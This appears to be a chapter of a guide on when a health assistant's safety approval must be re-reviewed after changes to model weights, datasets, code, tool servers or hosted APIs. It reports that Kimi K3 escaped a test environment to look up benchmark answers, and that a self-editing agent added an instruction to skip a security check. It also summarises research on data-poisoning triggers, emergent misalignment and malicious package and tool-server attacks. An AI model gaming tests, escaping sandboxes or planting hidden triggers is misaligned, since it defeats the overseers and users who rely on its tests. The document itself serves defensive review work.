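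## Changes to downloaded weights and datasets

An update to a downloaded file has no effect until somebody installs it. The health assistant's team can keep its approved safety classifier running for months while it tests the next one, and it can do the same with the medical articles behind its search index. The host decides when to update the open-weight model, and it may install a new version without asking the team. How much testing an update needs depends on what changed in the files, which may not be clear from the publisher's label.

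### A file replaced under the same name

Suppose the classifier's repository now offers a file with the same name but a different hash. The test results for the old file may also hold for the new one, but the team has to compare the two files before it can assume so.

A short script can compare the weights in the two files layer by layer. If every number matches, the publisher has only repackaged the weights, and the old results still hold once the team has confirmed that the new file loads properly and gives the same answers to a few dozen inputs. If the numbers differ slightly everywhere, by about as much as rounding would, the file is probably a quantised copy. Larger differences suggest further training, and different layer sizes mean a different model. The comparison doesn't measure the effect on safety, because a little training can alter a model's behaviour a great deal while barely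 changing its weights.

If the publisher can't explain why a file was replaced, or doesn't answer, the team should keep using its stored copy and treat the new file as an untested model from an unknown source, because someone else may have taken over the repository.

Some variants come as adapters, small files of adjustments that software adds to the base weights when loading them. A new adapter leaves the base file and its hash unchanged, so the team needs to record a separate hash for the adapter.

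### Changed chat templates and tokenisers

The chat template marks who is speaking, orders the parts of a conversation and sometimes adds a default system prompt. The tokeniser then turns this text into numbered pieces. A publisher might list a change to either file as a formatting fix in the change log.

The text around a request can determine whether a model's fault appears. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on a mixture of data that included examples of cheating on tests. Under one system prompt, 15.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning that a grading model judged them to show harmful intentions. With the same weights and an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate stayed close to that of the original model.

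Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, saw something similar in Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The model's misalignment and persuasion scores differed several-fold between two test configurations. Anzen also warns that some of its refusal figures reflect the provider's filters as well as the model.

When a template or tokeniser changes, the team can find out without running the model which old test results still hold. A model's response depends on the numbered pieces of text it receives, so the team can convert its stored test conversations with the old and new files and compare the outputs. Where the pieces are identical, the old result still holds. If a tokeniser fix affects only accented letters, perhaps ten of the 400 regression prompts will differ, and the team can rerun those ten along with more prompts in the affected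 languages. A new template that adds a sentence to the system prompt will change all 400, so the team has to rerun the whole set.

The stored conversations should include long exchanges, tool results and several languages, because template errors often affect only one of these. The safety classifier has its own tokeniser, which the team should check separately. If a change to that tokeniser splits a drug name into unfamiliar pieces, the classifier may miss a dangerous question it used to catch.

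### New versions, and the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers have no common standard for version numbers, so a small increase in the number may not mean a small change to the model. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3, with substantially more computing power used for post-training.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than K3, although the version number changed only slightly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

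Maier (2026) describes the test in more detail in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and succeeds if it makes the program run code of the attacker's choice. The 90.5% figure allows three attempts at each task.

According to Maier, Moonshot found that this skill grew steadily as the company scaled up post-training. It traced the growth to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Moonshot removed both but kept general coding tasks. This lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points the uncut version had gained over K3. General coding practice probably accounts for much of the remaining skill.

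The cuts may still have been worthwhile. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that push the absolute frontier of cyber capability. K3.1 Pro meets that standard if, as Moonshot says, it remains behind the best closed models. But a downstream team needs to compare the new model with the one it approved, and the new model's hacking ability is more than double.

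The release announcement might not have alerted the team. A reviewer who sorts updates by type, as the proposal on the OECD's site recommends, could read "removed cyberattack data" and file the release under safety improvements. A health team would also have a good reason to want the new version, because the share of false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3% on Moonshot's own stress test.

If the assistant's host moved from K3 to K3.1 Pro, the team could keep its test questions, its reference answers and its results from testing the safety classifier alone. The team would have to repeat every test in which the language model writes an answer or chooses an action, including tests the new version seems certain to pass, such as those for medical accuracy.

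The team should also check whether the approval relied on low test scores. Reviewers might have accepted a loosely isolated environment for the assistant's tools because K3 was not very good at breaking out of one. Tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies that evaluate AI models, would have given them some evidence for this. In their simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

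Those results don't cover K3.1 Pro. A low capability score is evidence of low risk only for the version tested, so an approval that depends on such a score should lapse when the version changes. The team would then need to test the tool environment again before installing the new model. Constantin notes that even K3 escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

Staying on an old version also carries risk. According to AsiaOne, the developer of an open-weight model is less able to update its safeguards once the files are widely distributed. If Moonshot announces a serious fault in K3, the team should review the version it is already running.

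### Fine-tuned and merged variants

Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and publish the result. Many of these variants keep the original model's name, which may lead people to rely on the original's safety tests.

A model's family name guarantees very little about how it was fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) studied how fine-tuning degrades safety, using 14 models from two families of small models on Hugging Face, a large model repository. Nine were from the Llama-3.2-1B family and five from Qwen3-1.7B. The candidates included variants for writing code, calling functions and cybersecurity, as well as some that their makers had trained on harmful data or altered to stop refusing. Only some of the model pages had safety notes.

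A variant can also become less safe without anyone intending it. Researchers have known this since at least 2023, when Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites that paper and three later ones for the finding that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. Such data contains no toxic text for a filter to remove.

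The choice of harmless training examples also affects a model's safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers selected ordinary examples that affected the model in similar ways to harmful ones, and found that training on them weakened its safety. Two variants trained on equally harmless-looking medical conversations could therefore differ in how often they refuse requests, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

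*DataShield* (2026) compares Llama3-8B's internal activity as it reads harmful requests, before and after harmless fine-tuning. One score tracks how strongly the model registers a request as harmful, and another tracks its tendency to comply. Both rose after fine-tuning. The model could still tell which requests were harmful but had become more willing to answer them.

To test a variant, the assistant's team has to send it harmful requests and grade the replies. If the team only asked it to label requests as safe or unsafe, the variant might do as well as its parent model and still answer more of the unsafe ones.

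Fine-tuning on a narrow task can do more than weaken a model's refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later experiments produced it by training models on wrong answers about health, law, cars and other subjects. A medical variant trained on a badly checked dataset might therefore give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, as well as repeat the errors it was taught.

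Training data can change a model's broader behaviour even if it contains no errors. In another experiment that Clarke and colleagues describe, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 208 bird names that had gone out of use since the 19th century. The model learned the names and also took on a broader 19th-century persona. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

Fine-tuning does not always do lasting damage. In one model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment. But the same kind of example can weaken a different model's refusals, so a variant that a developer says it has "fixed" with more training is a new variant that needs testing.

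The assistant's team can use the parent model's results to decide which variants to try and to check whether a fault is new, but not to approve a variant. The team should repeat the refusal tests in full, along with the accuracy tests and a set of open-ended questions outside medicine, because emergent misalignment may appear only in the answers to those questions. The same applies to a variant that the team trains itself.

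Merged models also need a new safety review. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, and involves no new training data that a reviewer could inspect. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists merging among the ways unsafe behaviour may pass from one model to another. The merged model needs its own tests, even if the original models did well on theirs. The survey also treats as an open question whether protections that hold in one version survive a long series of different updates, which is a reason for caution about a variant built from another variant.

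### Certified limits on updates

Developers could plan this testing more easily if they could prove in advance that an update was harmless. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) offers a limited proof of this kind. Its method calculates how far a model's weights can move before performance on a chosen test might fall below a set limit. Any update within those bounds is guaranteed not to fall below the limit on that test, whatever data or training method produced it.

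The condition is:

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

θ′ is a possible set of weights, and T is the region of permitted weights around the current ones. For an input x with correct answer y, φ measures failure, for example as one minus the accuracy. E is the average over all inputs the model might receive, and δ is the highest acceptable failure rate.

In its simplest form, T gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. The method calculates the worst result that any combination of weights within those limits could produce, then widens the limits as far as it can without breaking the condition. If later training pushes a weight past a limit, the developer moves it back to that limit. When updating the model several times in a row, the developer keeps the weights inside the regions for all the earlier tasks.

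Since nobody can test every possible input, the proof uses a sample and adds a margin for chance. With N test inputs and confidence 1 − β, the worst-case failure rate on the sample must be no higher than:

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

For 400 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is √(2.996/800), or 6.1 percentage points. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 10% would therefore require a worst-case failure rate of 3.9% or less on the sample. Guaranteeing 1% would take about 15,000 inputs, with no failures on any of them for any permitted weights. A single fixed model needed only 300 tests without a failure for the same 1% bound. The number is much higher here partly because the formula does not account for low failure rates varying less from sample to sample.

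The experiments on text tested hate-speech classifiers rather than a chatbot. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took five models that turn text into lists of numbers, left them unchanged, and trained a layer on top of each to recognise hate speech. They then updated only that layer on five other hate-speech datasets. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original dataset, and the updated classifiers sometimes did as well on the new datasets as classifiers updated with an ordinary training method.

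The assistant's safety classifier might have a similar design. If the team retrained only the classifier's final layer and stayed within the certified limits, it could reasonably skip the test that the guarantee covers, but it would still have to run the others. Even with overall accuracy guaranteed, the classifier could get better at classifying insults and worse at classifying self-harm. The guarantee also holds only if real messages resemble the sample. A new tokeniser would void the guarantee too, because the final layer would receive different inputs.

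The method is not yet practical for whole language models. Its worst-case estimates become looser as a network gets deeper, so the permitted ranges for the early layers can shrink until those layers are effectively frozen. In principle, a downstream team could check whether a supplier's new weights fall inside a certified region, but an update as large as the one from K3 to K3.1 Pro would almost certainly fall outside any region a developer could certify today.

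### Poisoned data and the limits of screening

Developers commonly screen training data for harmful content. Screening catches obvious problems, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass screening and still make a small research model misaligned. A clean screening report therefore doesn't justify skipping tests of the model trained on that data.

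Testing a model trained only on the dataset can also miss the problem. In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these examples, never answered in German.

The researchers then mixed in 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users. The model trained on the mixture answered 72% of questions in German when the prompt contained the name Michael, and none when it didn't. The extra training time doesn't explain this, because training for as many steps on the suspect lists alone produced no German. Using twenty times as many suspect lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

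Clarke and colleagues propose a simple explanation. Let *a* be how strongly the model connects German with number lists, and *b* how strongly it connects German with the name Michael. In the suspect data, the lists and the name always appear together, so training establishes only that:

a + b = 1

The model can satisfy this by connecting German mainly with the lists, so the habit doesn't show up in ordinary conversation, which has no lists to continue. The clean data contain lists without the name or the German influence, which pushes *a* towards 0 and *b* towards 1. The name alone then triggers German answers.

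The process that produced the harmless German answers also led Qwen3-8B to give misaligned answers under a system prompt that asked it only to pass the grading script. When all 970 training examples showed cheating with that prompt, the misalignment rate was 6.7%. It rose to 15.7% when ordinary answers replaced four-fifths of the examples.

The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the suspect ones in task and format, and unrelated training data weakened it. In the German experiment, the effect also required a minimum number of suspect examples. When the suspect set was large enough, Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned the German habit even without any clean data.

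Suppose the assistant's team downloads 5,000 medical conversations, trains a trial model on them and finds nothing wrong. It then adds 100,000 conversations of its own and trains the final model. The trial result is little evidence that the final model is safe, so the team has to repeat its tests on the final model. Those tests could still miss a hidden trigger, because they can detect one only if they include it or something close to it. Varying the names, prompts and formats in the regression set makes detection more likely, but the team can't try every possible trigger. It should therefore also ask who made the downloaded dataset and whether anyone has changed it since publication.

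### Training data, search indexes and test sets

The effects of a dataset correction depend on how the team uses the data. A team could use the same collection of medical articles to train the model, to fill the search index and to supply the correct answers for testing.

A model's weights are set during training, so they don't change if a publisher later deletes an incorrect article from the training data. A search index stores text outside the model, so once the team rebuilds the index without the article, the assistant can no longer retrieve it. The model may still give the wrong answer if its training data contained the same claim.

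A correction to a test set can undermine the assistant's approval even if the assistant hasn't changed. Suppose the reviewers required a score of 95% on 200 questions about doses, and the assistant got 192 right, or 96%. The publisher then corrects the reference answers to six questions. The corrections show that five of the assistant's answers marked right were wrong, and one marked wrong was right. Its corrected score is 192 − 5 + 1 = 188, or 94%, which is below the required 95%.

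The team can check this by re-marking the stored answers, without running the assistant. If the score stays above the limit and none of the newly discovered errors is dangerous, a note in the baseline is enough. In this case, the system has failed the test that the reviewers used to approve it, so it needs a re-review even though no component has changed.

Test sets can also lose their value even when their contents don't change. If a developer trains a new version of a model on data that include a published test, the model may have memorised the answers. The team should keep some of its questions private. It should also block web search when a test is meant to measure what the assistant can answer unaided, because K3 searched for answers online.

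### A withdrawn dataset

The best-known withdrawal is that of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled it, took it offline after researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that it included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed.

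By then, developers had already used LAION's data to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. The cleaned list helps anyone who trains a new model but doesn't change existing ones. Gong and colleagues point out more generally that removing an original source may not eliminate its effects on systems already built from it.

An organisation using one of those generators would not have detected the problem through its own monitoring, because the file hash would still have matched and every regression test would have given the same results as before. The approval had assumed that the training data were lawful, and only news of the withdrawal could have shown that this might be false. When a publisher withdraws a dataset because of its content, organisations should therefore re-review any system whose model might have been trained on it.

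The organisation can't complete that review by testing the model, because trying to make a model produce such images would be illegal in many countries. It has to rely on records of the training data instead. It should ask the developer which release of the dataset was used and what was filtered out before training. If the developer can't say, replacing the model is the safer choice. A replacement trained on the cleaned data is a new version, and the organisation has to test it like any other.

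The same questions apply to models derived from an affected one. Gong and colleagues caution that similar failures in several descendants don't prove that the models inherited the fault, because the failures may have some other common cause. To tell the difference, the organisation needs records of which model came from which. If a variant's publisher kept no such records, the organisation can't rule out inheritance.

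### When rebuilding the index is enough

The health assistant's team will usually face much smaller corrections. The publisher of its medical articles might fix a wrong dose in one article and remove three outdated ones. The team can list the differences between the old and new datasets and find the test questions that retrieve the changed passages. If it builds the index the same way as before and those questions now get correct answers, it can use the new index without a re-review.

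After a dosing error is corrected in an article the assistant uses, the team first has to make sure that the old text doesn't survive somewhere else. The assistant may have stored complete answers for reuse, or kept summaries of earlier conversations that repeat the wrong dose. The team should clear the stored answers that drew on the article and search the saved summaries for the old figure. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, one successful attempt is enough to prove that bad information can influence a system, but a recovery has to cover every place from which the information could resurface. The survey found little evidence on how well repairs reach later copies.

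A larger update may need more than rebuilding the index. If the publisher adds thousands of articles about poisons, the assistant will retrieve different material for many questions, even though no existing passage is wrong. The experiments on document search showed that even harmless passages can change which requests a model refuses, so the team should run the full regression set on the new index before using it.

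| Correction | Response |
|---|---|
| The publisher fixes or removes a few articles that the team uses only for search | Rebuild the index and rerun the affected questions |
| The publisher adds or removes a large share of the articles, or a whole subject | Rebuild, run the full regression set, and start a re-review if harmful answers increase |
| The wrong article led the assistant to give users dangerous advice | Rebuild at once, then re-review why the tests and safeguards missed it |
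| The team also fine-tuned a model on the wrong articles | Rebuild, test the model without search, and re-review the system if the errors persist or the team retrains the model |
| The wrong articles also supplied reference answers for tests | Mark the stored answers again, and re-review if a score falls below its limit |

The fine-tuned model needs to be tested without search because a correct passage can mask errors the model has learned. The assistant may give the right dose when the search finds the corrected article, but the wrong one when a user's spelling mistake prevents the search from finding it.

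## Changes to code, packages and tools

The assistant's behaviour can change even when its weights and search index exactly match the approved baseline, because ordinary code controls what the model reads and what happens to its answers. Code also tends to change more often than models. An agent library may have a new release every week, and installing it usually also installs other packages that the team never chose.

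### Code that can make the assistant less safe

Before each answer, the assistant's code assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the conversation so far and the retrieved passages. When a conversation grows too long, the code drops the oldest messages. If an update makes it drop them sooner, a user who mentioned kidney disease at the start may get a dose meant for someone with healthy kidneys.

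The agent library controls which tools the model can use and whether the user has to confirm an action first. Other code passes messages to the safety classifier. When the classifier takes too long to respond, this code either blocks the message or lets it through. An update can change which it does without changing the classifier's hash.

Some code runs only when software loads a model. Model repositories can include programs as well as weights, and some older weight file formats can hold instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, keep instructions out of the weight file, but the repository can still include programs that run when the model loads.

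Outside tools are the easiest part to overlook. Each has a written description that the model uses to determine when to call the tool and what information to send it. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a program called an MCP server sends the descriptions to the assistant. If another company runs the server, that company can change part of the assistant's prompt without anyone on the team installing anything. If the description of the drug-interaction checker changed from "send the names of the medicines" to "send the names of the medicines and the user's medical history", the model would probably start sending the history. The team should keep a copy of every description in the baseline, compare it with the current description at each connection, and block a changed tool until somebody has read the new text.

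Some agent systems also edit their own instructions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent improved another by rewriting its instructions. Some rigged test tasks led the agent doing the rewriting to add a lasting instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks. If an update to the agent library turns on this kind of self-editing, the team should treat it as a trigger for a new safety review, because the assistant could then drift from its baseline without any further release from a supplier.

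### Four questions for sorting updates

Most code updates don't affect safety. To find the ones that might, a team can check whether an update changes the model's input, what the model can do, what the system blocks or what the system logs. If it changes none of these, the usual software tests and a log entry are enough. If it changes any of them, the system needs a targeted re-test, which repeats only the tests whose results the change could affect.

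| Question | Example of an update | What to re-test |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model see? | The library drops old messages sooner | Long conversations in which an early detail matters |
| What can it do? | The messaging tool no longer asks the user to confirm | Every test in which the model chooses an action |
| What does the system block? | Messages pass unchecked when the classifier is slow | Harmful requests, with the classifier deliberately delayed |
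| What does it log? | The library stops saving tool calls | Whether the nurse can still find and follow a flagged conversation |

The logging question is included because the system was approved on the assumption that a nurse would look at flagged conversations within a day. An update could break the flagging without changing any of the system's answers.

Changelogs are a poor guide to whether an update affects the system, since maintainers may not know how others use their code. The team can learn more by replaying its stored test conversations through the old and new code, using the model's recorded answers instead of calling the model. It then compares the exact text and tool list that each version would have sent to the model, the filter's decisions and the log entries. If everything matches, the update made no difference in those conversations. The replay can still miss code that runs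 only in rare situations or only on the live servers.

### A code change that altered Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code upstream of the bot, and the update unexpectedly added old instructions to its prompt. Grok then began to echo extremist views from the posts it was answering. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

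xAI tested the added instructions to find the ones responsible. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its findings on his blog. Willison (2025) lists three lines: one told the bot not to be afraid of offending people, another told it to reflect the tone of the post, and the third told it to reply "just like a human". A reviewer reading the instructions might have objected only to the first.

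The underlying model had not changed. In its full statement, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces, xAI describes testing each new model alone and then connected to the bot, with its system prompt and tools. The statement doesn't make clear whether the code update bypassed these tests or the tests failed to catch the problem.

The assistant's team could guard against both by checking the prompt on the live system. The assistant's code can hash the standing instructions in every outgoing request and raise an alarm if the hash isn't on the approved list. At xAI, such a check could have raised an alarm at the first affected reply, but staff noticed the behaviour only the next morning.

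After finding the cause, xAI deleted the instructions and simulated the conversations that had set off the bad replies. It also said no other service using its models was affected. A company that used Grok through the API would therefore have had reason to ask xAI about the incident, but not to repeat its own whole safety review.

A week later, xAI reported a fault in Grok 4 that didn't depend on a code change. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model searched the web when users asked for its surname and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompts to fix this. The four questions apply only to updates, so the team also needs its scheduled tests to catch changes in what tools return.

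### A compromised package

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models. The malicious code searched for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attackers' access to Trivy, a security scanner the project used when building its releases.

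PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined the files. LiteLLM says the files were available for about 40 minutes. A team checking its own records should use a longer window than either. LiteLLM, for example, tells users to check any installation made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day.

PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically. Users of the project's official Docker image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) were not affected because the image specified fixed versions of its dependencies. Others may have installed LiteLLM unknowingly, because agent frameworks can install it as a dependency. The assistant's inventory should show such indirect dependencies.

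The four questions wouldn't have helped here. The attackers didn't alter the prompt, the tools or the filters, so the regression set would have given the same results. But they might have been able to use the stolen keys to read users' health questions. If the team had installed either version, it would have had to replace every key on the affected machines, as LiteLLM advises, and then find out what the attackers could have reached. A confirmed compromise should trigger a re-review even if every safety test passes, because the approval assumed that the assistant's data were private.

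### A malicious tool server

In September 2025, someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages. It let AI assistants send email through the company Postmark, which was not involved in making it. According to Postmark, the impostor won users' trust with 15 harmless versions. The next version, 1.0.16, contained a backdoor that sent a hidden copy of each email to an outside server. The security company Koi discovered the backdoor and found that it was a single line of code.

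Koi describes a tool that developers had come to rely on, and warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. The dates in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) suggest a much shorter history, with the package appearing on 15 September and the malicious version two days later. If so, the package's 15 clean versions were weak evidence that it was safe. Koi's estimate that about 300 organisations were using the package is also a guess based on download counts.

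A model using this tool would have received a normal description and a report that the email had been sent. Testing the assistant's answers would not have revealed the problem, but the team could have sent a test email and compared the recipients it had specified with those in the email service's log. This check is worth repeating after every update to a tool that handles private messages. Koi also points out that deleting a package from npm doesn't remove it from machines where it is already installed, so a withdrawn tool may still be in use.

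PyPI recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release, so others have time to find malware. Three days would have been long enough for LiteLLM. For postmark-mcp, a three-day wait would have ended on 20 September, but OSV's public advisory, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared only on 26 September. A waiting period helps against malware that researchers find quickly. If a tool has access to users' messages, somebody should also read the changed code.

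### An abandoned name with a new owner

Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's name and the model's name. If the author deletes the account, anyone can register the author's name and upload a different model under the old model's name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 that an attacker could use this to gain access to other people's systems.

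The danger is easier to notice when an author deletes a model than when they transfer it, because after a deletion, downloads fail until somebody takes over the name. Suppose another company buys the developer of the assistant's safety classifier, and the developer moves its models to the buyer's account and deletes its old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name and uploads a model under it, the redirect stops and the team's next download fetches the stranger's file, with no interruption to alert the team.

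Unit 42 found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered customers models whose owners were missing. To demonstrate the risk, the researchers registered an abandoned name for each service and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access to the hosting environment once the service deployed the model. They removed the code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

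Google received a report of the problem in February 2025. It now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and stops customers from deploying them. The assistant's classifier is safe from this if the team installs it from the team's internal copy or from a fixed revision, which the stranger's repository wouldn't contain. For the open-weight model, the team should ask whether the host fetches models by name alone.

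### Installing a fix before reviewing it

Delaying an update is risky when attackers already know about the flaw it fixes. Suppose the assistant's website runs on PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) said it was "imperative that you update now".

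If the team's rules had required two weeks of testing before any update, the website would have stayed vulnerable until 4 November. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. In *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026), a developer who helped to secure more than 300 websites within a day mentions a researcher who broke into a deliberately unpatched server in about 19 hours. After WordPress released an emergency fix in July 2026, attackers were exploiting the flaw within about 90 minutes, according to *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (UT Austin RSOC, 2026).

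The team had few good ways to gain time. Deniz notes that PHP's temporary settings were not complete fixes, and that someone bypassed the internet company Cloudflare's protective rules in a public contest. The team could also have taken the website offline. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that governments across Europe began taking their servers offline. For a health assistant, a few hours offline would probably do less harm than a leak of users' questions, but two weeks would be hard to justify.

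Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was excessive, which is debatable. Attackers did exploit the flaws, but Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concludes that the world largely averted a wave of mass hacks. That is weak evidence that waiting would have been safe, since fast patching may have prevented them.

The PHP fixes were not meant to change the prompt, tools, filters or logs, so the team could reasonably install them first and check afterwards. The check should start by confirming that every server is running the fixed version. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP and how to tell that the update had taken effect. Deniz says his team avoided that work because it already had an inventory.

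The team should then look for signs of an earlier break-in, as *After Black October* (Lojo, 2026) advises. It should search its logs from at least 17 October, because a fix doesn't remove an attacker already inside. Finally, it should run the regression set and confirm that the filters and logs still work, in case the update had side effects.

A check after installation can't recover stolen data, withdraw a harmful answer that a user has already read, or prove that the fix is complete. PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one resulted from an incomplete October fix.

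The LiteLLM attack shows the opposite danger, because it harmed the people who installed the newest version immediately. The team can keep a waiting period for ordinary updates and make an exception for security fixes. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that automate updates, do this by default. Since an attacker can call any release a security fix, the exception should apply only when a separate advisory describes the flaw and names the fixed version.

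### Triggers without a changed file

A newly published vulnerability can undermine an approval even when every hash still matches. Two days after the October fixes, someone disclosed another PHP flaw, this one in the feature that tracks file upload progress. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP planned to fix it in its November updates, about four weeks later. Until then, the team would have had no fix to install, but it could have switched the feature off, as PHP recommended. A published vulnerability should trigger a re-review when outsiders can reach the affected code and the team can neither fix nor disable it.

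Old decisions about vulnerabilities also need regular review. Whittaker recounts that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, another group used AI to help develop working attacks. If a bug is accepted because it seems impossible to exploit, the team should record the reason and review the decision every few months, or sooner if someone publishes a related attack.

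A change of maintainer is a weaker warning, since most such changes are harmless. LiteLLM, for example, appointed new maintainers as part of its recovery. The best-known harmful case is XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust, became a co-maintainer and added a backdoor to two releases in early 2024.

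When a package gets a new owner, the team can keep running the approved version, pause automatic updates and read the changes in the next release. It can't do this with a tool that another company runs, because a new owner can change the tool immediately. If the company that runs the drug-interaction checker is sold, the team should therefore review what data the assistant sends to the checker, if possible before the new owner takes control.

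The main problem with an abandoned project is that nobody will fix its next flaw. PHP had already stopped supporting versions 8.1 and earlier when the October flaws became public. According to Deniz, the PHP project published only minimal source-code fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1, which users had to build into their own copies. Projects often announce in advance when support will end, so the team can put the date in the baseline and start testing a replacement several months before then.

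Maintainers often abandon small projects without announcing it. An unanswered security report or the deletion of the owner's account is better evidence of this than a long gap between releases, because a simple, finished library may need no updates. If the abandoned package only formats dates, the team can note the problem and replace the package at the next convenient release. If it handles passwords, users' messages or the safety filter, the team should start a re-review and replace it before anyone finds a flaw.

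## Changes behind a hosted API

The health assistant's team has no copy of the hosted model that answers hard questions, so it can't keep running that model as it could a package whose maintainers had abandoned it. The provider can replace the model, change its filtering or shut it down, while the team controls little more than the model name it requests.

### How an alias moves

When a request uses an alias, the provider's software looks up the version currently assigned to that alias and sends the request there. The provider can therefore move every customer using the alias to a new version by changing one entry, and their requests still succeed with no change to their code.

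Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under the name `deepseek-chat` in nineteen months, or about one every two months. A team that reviewed its system once a year would have missed most of them.

Customers may also get little time to prepare. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation page *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release. The assistant's team needs two weeks for a full round of tests. Anthropic advised customers to use fixed versions in production.

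It can be hard to find out later when an alias moved. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when `gpt-4o` had started to point to the August 2024 snapshot. One reply listed each alias's current target but not when it had changed. Without the date, the assistant's team couldn't tell which version had produced each stored conversation. Logging the model name that the API returns with each response solves this if that name is more specific than the alias.

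Aliases are still useful for testing. The team can run its regression set every night on both the approved snapshot and the alias. If the results shift only for the alias, the alias probably points to a new version, and the team has test results for that version before any user sees it.

### What a fixed version leaves open

If a customer notices odd behaviour under a fixed model ID, Anthropic considers the most likely cause to be a change to the surrounding infrastructure, such as the safety classifiers. Using a fixed snapshot therefore narrows down the likely causes, but it can't prevent every change.

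Not every provider makes clear which model names are fixed. OpenAI's list of "all available snapshots and aliases" for GPT-6 Astra has only one name, `gpt-6-astra`, so the team would have to ask whether it is a snapshot or an alias.

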